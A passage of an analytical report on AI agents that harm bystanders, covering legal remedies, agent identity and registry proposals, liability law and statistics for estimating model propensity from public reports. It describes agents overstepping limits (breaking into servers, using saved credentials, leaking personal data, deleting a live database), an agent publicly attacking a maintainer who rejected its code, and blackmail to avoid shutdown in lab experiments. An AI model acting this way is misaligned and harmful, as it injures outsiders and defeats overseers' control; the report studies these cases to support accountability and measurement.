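| SB 53 (California) | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Little, as the duty to report falls on developers | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
| AI Act (EU) | Complain to a national authority | Only if the agent also breaks one of the Act's own rules | Possibly, if the agent passes for a human |
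| Digital Services Act (EU) | Notify the site that hosts the content | Qualifies if national law treats it as illegal | Not covered |
| CAN-SPAM Act (US, 2003) | Complain to the Federal Trade Commission | Not covered | Qualifies if it advertises something |

The Digital Services Act suits the matplotlib case best. A hosting company that serves people in the EU must give them a way to report illegal content, decide on each report carefully, and tell the person who complained what it decided. GitHub therefore has a legal duty, at least to Europeans, to handle reports that it could otherwise handle at its discretion. The victim doesn't need to know anything about the model or the operator to file a report. This process can get the content removed, but it doesn't identify the operator.

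American anti-spam law requires a commercial email to include the sender's postal address, which partly identifies the sender, and a way to opt out. The iLands agents that emailed Ernie Smith were selling a service, so the law probably applied to them. It probably didn't apply to AI Village's thank-you notes, which advertised nothing.

European data protection law may go further. Anyone who gathers personal data about people from sources other than those people generally has to inform them, and the exemption for private households doesn't cover publishing the result on the open internet. By this reasoning, an operator in the EU whose agent researches a stranger and writes about them owes that stranger a notice. An operator who doesn't read the agent's posts is very unlikely to send one.

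### Notices to people who noticed nothing

A reporting channel doesn't help people who don't know that anything happened. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' conduct, which included using exposed passwords, injecting commands into databases and servers, and spamming other people's websites. US breach laws require notice when personal information leaks, but a company may have no right to notice if an agent only explored its servers.

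*Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access* (Riley, 2026) reports that Washington's attorney general recommended in November that the state require organisations using AI to tell residents when an agent accesses their personal information without authorisation. If legislators adopt it, the rule would cover people like those whose details the agents in Shapira and colleagues' study gave away, but the organisation would have to find out first.

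Other proposals from late 2026 do not cover outsiders. The European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act, described in William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them before buying something. This protects the agent's user but does not help a shopkeeper or maintainer who has to deal with the agent.

### Getting a name from a court

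In the United States, a victim can sue an unknown person, usually under the name John Doe, and ask the court for permission to demand records from the platform. Many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit and an attempt to notify the anonymous defendant, who can object. If the court grants permission, GitHub would have to produce the account's email address and login records. The victim would then demand records from the email company or internet provider behind those, and continue from company to company until one has a customer's name.

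Each step takes weeks and costs legal fees, and companies delete logs in the meantime. If the operator used a rented server and a throwaway email address, the records might not identify them. Finding out whose computer an agent runs on is nearly impossible for a volunteer with no budget. Shambaugh called it "impossible" in his first post, though he later found clues to the operator's location himself.

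### Signed requests

Some technical proposals would let websites check which company's agent is visiting. The best developed is Web Bot Auth, which engineers are working on at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. The company that runs the agent keeps a private cryptographic key secret and publishes the matching public key at a fixed address on its own website.

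Whenever the agent requests a page, its software uses the private key to sign the site's name and a short period of validity. It sends the signature with the request, along with the public key's location. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, and a copied signature soon expires and works only for the site it names.

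OpenAI began signing the requests of its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's cloud business can check such signatures for the websites they serve. A signature proves which company sent a request, so signing would have settled part of the quarrel between Cloudflare and Perplexity. The main part would have remained, because the disputed visitors identified themselves as Chrome, and a visitor who wants to look like Chrome won't sign.

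A signature also identifies the company that owns the key, and that company may have millions of users. An individual running an agent at home could create a key and publish it on a website registered under a pseudonym. The agent's signatures would then show that the same agent had returned, but not who owns it. A signature would have added nothing in the case of MJ Rathbun, because the agent worked through a logged-in GitHub account and GitHub already knew which account was acting.

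### Identifiers for agents

Tying an agent to a person requires a record of who runs it. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that each running instance of an AI system should have its own identifier, partly because someone harmed by a malfunctioning system may not know whom to contact to shut it down. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), they argued more broadly that training models to behave well will not be enough and that agents also need shared systems outside the model. One such system would attribute an agent's actions to a particular person or company, to build trust and discourage misuse.

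The most concrete proposal for tracing an agent to its owner came out of a workshop that the Center for AI Safety and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, held in August 2026. In the scheme Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe, an agent would register with an independent registry, which would record the responsible person or company and issue a pseudonymous identifier. The agent would show this identifier to the sites it deals with. As with a car's number plate, strangers could learn little from it, but the registry could trace it to the owner.

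The registry would also hold a profile of the agent, listing the models it uses, how people have tested them, who provides the agent, who is responsible for it, and what that person has authorised it to do. Depending on the stakes, a site could ignore the registry, check only that the identifier exists, or ask for parts of the profile. A neutral third party would hold sensitive details and release them only through legal process after an agent had caused harm.

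Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge some problems. Somebody can copy an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another, so the registry would have to track its ancestry. Some agents last for milliseconds and others might last for years. Identity checks could also burden people, who would have to prove that they aren't agents.

The proposal calls the identifiers "pairwise", which in identity software usually means that each site sees a different one, so sites can't combine their records to track someone. This is a sound privacy protection, but it would also have stopped maintainers from noticing that one agent had opened pull requests in 95 repositories, unless each of them complained to the registry and the registry combined the complaints.

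Nobody runs such a system at scale. Hadfield and colleagues call the existing protocols early-stage and hope that industry will adopt the design without new laws. The closest system in daily use is probably Wikipedia's bot approval process, which requires a bot to have a known operator before it starts editing. An agent called TomWikiAssist skipped that process, but the volunteers who enforce it caught the agent within days.

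### Shambaugh's demands

In his third post, Shambaugh called for rules that require AI agents to be identified, make operators liable, let people trace an agent's owner, and oblige platforms to enforce these requirements. He argued that reputation keeps people honest only when others can find out who did what, and that an agent anyone can copy or delete has no reputation to protect.

Members of Congress have taken up the first demand with the same comparison to cars. IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with Mike Lawler in September, as saying that nobody can drive "without a license plate, without insurance". But the bill is mainly about organisations finding agents inside their own networks. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards and best practices for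 this, which would be more useful to a hospital than to a volunteer dealing with a hostile blog post.

Senator Mark Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would create a register of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. The draft covers agents that consumers authorise to act for them on platforms with more than 50 million American customers a month, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes S. 5051, a Senate bill that appears to be the introduced version. The bill would have NIST find or develop open standards for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions in a way that others can audit. The incentive to register is access to large platforms, which an agent with an ordinary account already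 has.

The comparison with cars also fails because an agent without an identifier looks like a person, whereas a car without a number plate is conspicuous and a police officer can stop it. A site that wants to catch unregistered agents therefore has to make everyone prove that they are human, or accept that any unlabelled account may be a person or an agent. Requiring proof would take away many people's anonymity to expose a few operators, and open-source software has always had contributors who use pseudonyms for good reasons. The workshop's design protects the operators of registered agents well, but it doesn't solve this problem for everybody else.

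Shambaugh himself raised a separate objection, that rules for the big developers don't apply to an open model that somebody has downloaded and runs at home. This supports his fourth demand, because an agent on a private machine still needs an account somewhere to reach strangers. GitHub, Google or Wikipedia can set conditions on that account regardless of the model behind it.

Registration is easy to evade, and somebody who wants to harass people will not register an agent under their own name. A careless operator might do so if OpenClaw asked during installation, and would have no particular reason to remove the label afterwards. If Shambaugh is right that his attacker's operator was probably negligent, a default like that could have helped him.

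One of Shambaugh's readers suggested charging agents $100 in cryptocurrency for each pull request instead of trying to identify them. Another wondered whether a determined enough agent would extort the money from random people. A more ordinary problem is that the fee, too, applies only to agents that identify themselves as agents.

### Who is liable for what an agent does

An agent isn't a legal person, so a victim has to sue a human or a company. Most legal commentary considers the operator first. Dickinson Wright cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. On that view, operators can't defend themselves by claiming that the agent acted on its own.

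California has a similar law, AB 316, in force since January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, as Srinivasan (2026) explains on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog. Whether MJ Rathbun acted alone, which has been argued over at length online, would therefore matter less in a California court. The operator still isn't automatically liable, because the victim has to prove the rest of the case. Srinivasan also thinks such laws assume a single agent with a clear chain of people behind it, and wants legislators to require traceability before harms involving many companies' agents reach the courts.

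The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate entity responsible for its own words. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the ruling doesn't bind American courts and came from a simple consumer dispute, though it thinks a system's autonomy is unlikely to be a complete defense. Moffatt was also a customer using the airline's own site, so a bystander's position is different.

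Courts have reached different results on defamation by AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025 after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, the service carried warnings about errors, and the host couldn't show that OpenAI was at fault or that he had suffered damage. In 2026, a Munich court issued a temporary injunction against Google, whose AI summaries had linked two publishers to scams. According to Techdirt, the system had confused them with other companies and made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements, unlike ordinary search results.

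MJ Rathbun's post is closer to the Munich case. It appeared on a public site with no warning that it might be false, and people believed it. By the same reasoning, the post would count as the statement of whoever ran the blog. Shambaugh would still face difficulties in an American court. Much of the post speculates about his motives, which judges may treat as opinion, so a claim would have to rest on the invented facts. If the court regarded him as a private person, he would generally have to prove at least negligence. The instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would help him prove it, as would the fact that the operator left the post up for six days after learning of the complaints.

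Public figures have a harder task because they must show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. It isn't obvious what that standard means when software wrote the statement. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements by its AI tools, and Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory for proving this state of mind "sensational". No court seems to have ruled yet on a defamatory post that an agent published without its operator's knowledge.

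Intent becomes a problem even sooner with break-ins. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional access without authorisation and lets victims sue if they lost at least $5,000, but an operator may not have intended their agent to enter a stranger's server. In August 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. According to William Fry's summary, the court held, on the evidence before it, that the user who directs the agent is the one who accesses Amazon's systems. That points towards operators as the ones who access a system, but the case concerned users who had deliberately sent the agent to Amazon.

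The suits against OpenAI may test the harder situation. A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has sued under California's computer access law, and Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, that could make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack something, but it would not cover defamation.

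Developers are trying to pass the risk on to their customers. One large provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright. Such a clause settles who pays between the provider and its customer, but a bystander who never signed it can still sue the developer, perhaps by arguing that the model was a defective product, if they can find out whose model it was.

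None of this helps the victim if nobody can find the operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, compares ordinary liability with two alternatives, one of which is a scheme that compensates people regardless of fault. Many countries already have funds that do this for people hit by drivers who fled or had no insurance. With a fund for agents, Shambaugh wouldn't have to find a defendant, but somebody would still have to establish that an agent caused the harm. He could give only a 95 percent probability that there had been an agent.

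## How much can bystanders' reports show about how a model tends to behave?

A bystander's report can get an agent switched off, and it may sometimes support a lawsuit. Researchers and developers also want to learn the model's propensity from it, meaning how likely the model is to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation.

A careful report can show that a behavior occurs outside tests, though it isn't always obvious where a test ends. *we should start looking for scheming in the wild*, which proposes searching everyday AI use for models that covertly pursue their own goals, counts a setting as "in the wild" if nobody created it to measure something. By that definition, OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, even though Hugging Face is a real company. MJ Rathbun's operator called the agent a social experiment but wasn't measuring how it would respond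 to a rejection, so its attack on Scott Shambaugh probably counts as behavior in the wild.

A report can't show how often the behavior occurs, or whether it came from the model or from something else in the agent's setup.

### From an act to a usable report

An agent's act becomes evidence about a model in four steps. A bystander notices the act, recognises it as an agent's, and reports it where researchers will see it. Then somebody ties the report to a particular model. The number of usable reports to expect is

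Expected reports = N × r × d

Here N is the number of encounters between bystanders and agents running on the model, r is the share of those encounters in which an agent commits the act, and d is the chance that an act gets through all four steps. The chances in this table are illustrative, and each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the previous one did.

| Step | Illustrative chance | What happened after the attack on Shambaugh |
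|---|---|---|
| A bystander notices the act | 0.5 | The agent tagged him and linked its post |
| They recognise it as an agent's | 0.4 | The account's profile and website made it fairly plain |
| They report it | 0.1 | He wrote four blog posts, and the press took up the story |
| Somebody ties it to a model | 0.25 | Nobody has, because the operator switched between several |

The product of the four chances is d = 0.005, or one act in 200. Because of the last row, the best-documented attack of its kind adds nothing to the count for any particular model.

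Now suppose that there are 10 million encounters and that an agent commits the act once in 100,000. Agents then commit it 100 times, and researchers can expect 0.5 usable reports. When many independent encounters each have a tiny chance of producing a report, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of getting none is e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or about 61 percent. Researchers would probably not have a single case that they could link to the model, even after agents had done the same thing to a hundred people.

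Real acts are not independent, which makes a period without reports even more likely. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and one company noticed them all at once. If acts come in clumps, reports do too, with longer gaps between them.

### What silence allows

A developer that has received no reports can still estimate how high r could be. The usual upper bound is the rate at which the chance of receiving no reports would be only 5 percent. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, N × r × d equals 3 at that rate, so the bound is 3 / (N × d). In the example this is 3 / 50,000, or 6 in 100,000.

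Statisticians call the simpler formula, 3 / N, the rule of three. It works when the observer would have seen every case, as in a small medical trial that tracks all its patients. In the example, it gives 3 in 10 million, which is 200 times too low. It allows for only three unreported acts, while the corrected formula allows for 600.

A single usable report leaves r very uncertain. With the same N and d, the 95 percent confidence interval for r runs from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 9,000. Even that range assumes a known value of d, and nobody knows d. If each of the four chances is off by a factor of two in the same direction, d is off by a factor of 16.

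The value of d also depends on the act. An agent that shames a maintainer in public draws attention to itself, while one that breaks in with a valid password and copies files doesn't. Suppose agents do both equally often, but a break-in is 100 times less likely to become a usable report. In the example, researchers would then have a 39 percent chance of hearing about at least one case of shaming and a 0.5 percent chance of hearing about a break-in. Anyone who ranked the two behaviors by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that shaming is more common.

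d also rises when people start looking. In September, after Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over the German wiki, volunteers began searching for similar places. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how they kept finding more sites where agents had gathered. A graph of reports from that month would show a jump, much of it due to the searching.

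Even choosing the right N is hard. An agent can retaliate for a rejection only if somebody rejects its work, so N should be the number of rejections, which is much smaller than the number of encounters. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* covers 4,274 closed pull requests that maintainers had not merged. But these came from coding products, and few of those agents will have had a blog on which to retaliate. Nobody seems to have counted how often people reject the work of OpenClaw agents.

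### Who gets heard

Shambaugh's report reached researchers partly because he is an engineer who maintains well-known software, writes a blog, and worked out within a day what sort of program he was dealing with. One of his readers could help him chart an account's activity on GitHub. Miss Kitty said in a comment under his fourth post that a stalker had set 300 bots on her. Her report got through the first two steps, as his did, but hardly anyone will find it there.

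*Scheming in the wild*, by Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), collects reports from X (formerly Twitter) for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation. They expect their collection to favour behavior dramatic enough to post about, witnesses who understand what they saw, and people whose employers let them share it. Programmers meet these conditions more often than most people. If most known incidents involve code, that may be because agents mostly write code, or because the people who work with code are the ones who post.

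Incident databases that rely on the news are also biased towards stories with a human victim. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of what they had collected. Counting its reports instead of its incidents can also be misleading. The database lists six reports under the matplotlib case, and one of them, *Report 6904*, is the Ars Technica article with the invented quotations, now marked as a retraction.

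### False reports

Hoaxes add reports of acts that never happened. Suppose researchers expect 0.5 genuine reports of some behavior, as in the example, and also 0.5 hoaxes. A lone report is then as likely to be fake as real. If the behavior is ten times rarer and the number of hoaxes stays the same, only one report in eleven is genuine. So the rarer and more sensational the behavior, the more a single report needs independent evidence. Shambaugh's report had some, including the 59 hours of activity, but he still put the probability that there was no agent at 5 percent.

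Outright fakes seem to be less common than wrong details. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, had AI agents compare 253 incident reports with the most detailed source available, such as a company's own account of what went wrong. They confirmed 168 as recorded and another 76 after a correction. Two conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed. One of the two had a headline blaming an AI agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

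That is about 1 percent false and 30 percent inaccurate, which is encouraging if you only want to know whether something happened. But the sources can be wrong too, and the corrections were usually to a number, a date or the name of the model. Researchers need the right name to learn how a model tends to behave.

### The model is only one of the causes

A bystander sees the combined effect of the model, a persona file, a scaffold, an operator's instructions and whatever the agent has stored in its memory. MJ Rathbun had a combative persona, timers that started it at all hours and an order to blog often, and it switched between several models. Any one of these could have made the difference, or the attack could have required all of them.

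In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate some of these causes. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. One was a control with OpenClaw's default files. Four had a different persona file, four a different model, and four different operating rules. Wilson and colleagues didn't let any agent edit its own persona file, to avoid the kind of drift that Shambaugh had described.

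| What varied | Average length of a post or comment | Frequency of disagreeing phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Persona file (four agents) | 9 to 261 words | 3 to 33 percent |
| Model (four agents) | 96 to 216 words | 14 to 20 percent |
| Control agent | 92 words | 11 percent |

The percentages are the number of phrases such as "I disagree" or "however" relative to the number of sentences. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the persona file has the largest effect on behavior. This fits the suspicion that MJ Rathbun's file mattered, but the design of their comparison makes that result more likely. They wrote the four personas to be as different as possible, including one who rarely speaks and one who argues with everybody, while the four models were not designed to differ in that way. They also told the persona agents at every session to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", but told the agents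 with different models only to engage with the platform. Each setting had one agent, so some of the smaller gaps could be ordinary variation between identical agents.

The study measured style, and disagreeing with somebody is very different from researching their history and attacking them. Still, if a page of text can raise an agent's figure from 3 to 33 percent on the same model, a bystander who reports that a model is quarrelsome may be describing its operator's preferences.

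Even when the model and the whole transcript are known, a bystander's report may not show how the model tends to behave. The Mythos 5 agent that argued with Sinan Can Demir had researched the people it wanted to accept its code, as MJ Rathbun had, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. But the Mythos 5 agent was doing a hacking exercise without the usual filters, while MJ Rathbun's operator had asked for bug fixes.

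The effect of the situation is clearest in figures from operators who searched their own records. Anthropic found six intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about 4 in 100,000, while the UK AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 in 100. The two counted somewhat different things, and most of Anthropic's runs may have had no internet access. But Mythos 5 appears in both sets of incidents, and the two rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, so a single number for its tendency to attack strangers would probably be far off in at least one of the settings.

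### Known models in artificial situations

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which model they are testing. The best-known are the agentic misalignment experiments that Lynch and colleagues published at Anthropic in 2025, which Shambaugh had in mind when he wrote about blackmail. The researchers tested 16 models from several developers as email agents in fictional companies. In the main scenario, the agent learned from emails that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs.

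The experimenters knew N, and d was 1 because they read every run. But they had designed the scenario to leave the agent hardly any other way to avoid being replaced, so 96 percent is the rate for a situation that almost no real agent will be in. The agent may also recognise a test. In a variant where Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded the scenario was real and in 6.5 percent of those where it concluded it was a test.

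*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) later reran two of the experiment's scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage, on models from several vendors, with two ways of prompting them to reason. None of the 48 answers included the harmful action. The models clearly refused in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, some answers were cut off partway, but the models had been refusing up to that point.

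This could mean that newer models are better behaved, or that their developers trained them on a well-known scenario. *Narration-of-Thought* notes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. The sample is also small. By the rule of three, 0 of 48 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 6 percent across all the models combined. The 48 answers include three for each combination of model, scenario and prompt, so each model had six chances to blackmail. Six refusals out of six are compatible with a true rate as high as 39 percent for that model.

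A bystander's report has one advantage over such experiments. MJ Rathbun's operator published no scenario beforehand that a developer could have trained a model to pass.

Shapira and colleagues came closer to real conditions, because their OpenClaw agents had working email accounts and dealt with people other than their owners. The researchers knew which model each agent ran on and had the full logs. They describe 16 cases, eleven in which the agents failed and five in which they resisted an attempt to trick or misuse them. When strangers gave orders that didn't look harmful, the agents obeyed most of them, and one agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. Another refused to reveal the social security number in an email but sent the whole email, number included, when asked for it.

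Like a bystander's report, these cases show that something can happen, but they are much better documented. Shapira and colleagues say they were looking for weaknesses, not estimating failure rates. They also describe only some of the attempts that failed, so the 11 failures and five successes don't give a failure rate.

Counting cases is also a poor way to compare the two models in the study. The study's companion website (Bau Lab, 2026) lists Ash, an agent that ran on Kimi K2.5, in eight of the 16 cases, but people tested Ash more than any other agent. The four Kimi K2.5 agents shared one chat server and the two Claude Opus 4.6 agents shared another, so even a full count of attempts would not separate the effect of the model from that of the owners and visitors on each server.

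The study also came across an incident similar to the attack on Shambaugh by accident. Ash had wiped its own email setup because a researcher, Natalie Shapira, wanted it to delete an email containing a made-up password. An agent from outside the laboratory then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing that password. The accusation was unfounded, since Shapira had asked for the deletion herself. The researchers could read every line their own agents wrote, but they were bystanders to the outside agent and learned of its post only because people outside the lab happened to see it and mention it. The post has since disappeared.

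### Counting public reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to produce statistics from what people post. They searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI together with words for deception or shock, and that contained an image or a link to a shared chat. The search returned 3,391,950 posts, and a cheap language model removed the obviously irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each of these from 0 to 9 on how strong the evidence was for scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer or user doesn't share) or related behavior. After they merged posts about the same event, 698 incidents scored 5 or more.

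To check the model's scoring, two people rated 52 posts by hand. They agreed with each other at 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model agreed with their joint verdict at 0.77. So the model scores posts about as well as an expert does. Neither can tell whether a screenshot is genuine, although shared chat links are hard to fake.

Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest passing mark. Only 30 scored 7 or more. One of these, the attack on Shambaugh, scored 8, and none scored 9. It is odd that a method built on transcripts gave its highest score to a case whose transcript no outsider has seen. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also write that the agent acted outside its deployer's intentions, but that claim rests on the word of an anonymous operator. Because the attack was entirely public, it isn't scheming by their definition. They classify it as "strategic misalignment", which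 requires several steps towards a goal the user didn't intend but doesn't require secrecy.

Shambaugh is also unusual in the collection because he was describing someone else's AI. Most of the examples that Shaffer Shane and colleagues print come from people describing their own, such as a user whose OpenClaw agent kept deleting emails after being told several times to stop. These people could see both what they had asked for and what they got, so they had a better view than a bystander has.

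The 4.9-fold growth in incidents, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, drew attention. Any of the three terms in the formula could have produced it. More agents were in use, since OpenClaw and several new models for agents came out during those months. People may have become more willing to post, especially since the last month began two days before the attack on Shambaugh. Or the models may have behaved worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to allow for changes in posting by counting all the posts that passed the first filter. That number rose 1.7-fold, which leaves a roughly 2.9-fold increase to explain. If the number of agents in use roughly tripled over the five months, r need not have changed.

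They acknowledge that a true estimate of propensity would need a count of the interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't. They compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects of medicines. Regulators use these reports to decide what to investigate, not to estimate how often side effects occur, and the comparison suggests using reports about agents the same way.

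### Rebuilding an incident

Wang and colleagues investigate reported agent failures in roughly that way. They treat each report as a claim that some feature of the situation caused the harm. They rebuild the situation offline in two versions that differ only in that feature, run current models in both, and use a program to check whether the harm occurred.

For example, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. In the rebuilt version, running the project's tests wipes the live data, while in the control the tests use a temporary database. Current models destroyed the data in about half of their runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs.

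Wang and colleagues built 108 such replications from 96 incidents. The harm occurred at least once in 89 percent of them. Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, and in at most 1 percent of control runs. In the replication of the Medicare portal incident, agents used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. This shows how easily agents can enter the area this way, but Wang and colleagues didn't have OpenAI's logs and can't be sure that the June incident happened like this.

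These percentages measure how often an agent makes the mistake when the hazard is present, because every run contains the hazard. The rate in the world, r, is that percentage multiplied by the share of encounters that contain the hazard. If an agent makes the mistake in a quarter of the cases where it could, and one encounter in 25,000 contains the hazard, then r is 1 in 100,000, as in the worked example. A replication provides the rate when the hazard is present, which a bystander could never get. The share of encounters that contain the hazard has to come from operators and developers, who know what their agents do day to day.

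Nobody seems to have published a dedicated rerun of the matplotlib case, although much of it would be easy to rebuild because the persona file, the pull request and the thread are public. An experimenter could put an agent with MJ Rathbun's file on a copy of GitHub, have a scripted maintainer close its pull request with Shambaugh's words, and count the runs in which the agent publishes something about him. Separate controls would each leave out one suspected cause, such as the paragraph about not standing down, the order to blog or the stated reason for the rejection. Since the operator never named the model that wrote the attack, the experimenter would have to try every plausible one. The contents of the agent's memory on 10 February would be the hardest part to recover.

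The number of runs also matters. Wang and colleagues calculate that 30 runs without harm leave an upper bound of about 11 percent on the rate of harm. Showing that fewer than one rejection in 1,000 leads to an attack would take about 3,000 runs without an attack for each model. That is affordable, but a model might detect that it is using a copy of GitHub. Running the experiment on the real site would avoid this problem, but it would expose maintainers to hostile agents without their consent.

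### Reports in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For an agent, one smaller claim might be that the agent will not harass people who refuse its work.

The most straightforward use of bystanders' reports is as a list of hazards that the argument has to cover. Before February 2026, a developer could have left out retaliation against maintainers because it hadn't thought of it, but now it would need a reason. The reports don't have to be representative for this, and some exaggeration doesn't matter much, because a developer can test whether its own model does the thing described. Wang and colleagues offer their replications for this purpose and say that running them on a new model costs between $0.54 and $47. The natural place to publish the results is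 the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and how it did in tests.

Reports can also count against a safety case. Suppose a developer claims that its agents attack people in at most 1 encounter in 10 million. With the N and d of the worked example, we would then expect at most one attack and 0.005 usable reports. If a verified report appears, either something with a 1-in-200 chance has happened, or people report far more of these acts than the developer assumed, or the claim is wrong. The claim is the first of these to doubt. This reasoning works only if the report names the right model, a condition the matplotlib case did not meet.

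A lack of reports is much less useful to the developer, because in the example as many as 600 attacks could have happened without anyone reporting one. Developers who cite an absence of complaints in a safety case should therefore give N and d and explain where they come from. They could also try to raise d. If every agent identified itself and its model, so that the second and fourth steps always succeeded, d would rise from 0.005 to 0.05. With the same lack of reports, the upper bound would then drop from 6 in 100,000 to 6 in a million. Public identifiers like those Hadfield and colleagues propose would thus help to measure agents' behavior as well as to trace their owners, if somebody could look up the model.

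Developers could also measure d by searching their transcripts for a particular kind of act and counting how many of the cases had already reached them as complaints. If a search found 60 such acts and bystanders had reported three, d would be about 5 percent. Anthropic's search found only three affected organisations. None had reported anything to the company, but zero out of three is compatible with any d up to 63 percent. A larger search would give a better estimate, though probably one that is too high, because the acts that stand out in a transcript are likely to be the ones that bystanders noticed too.
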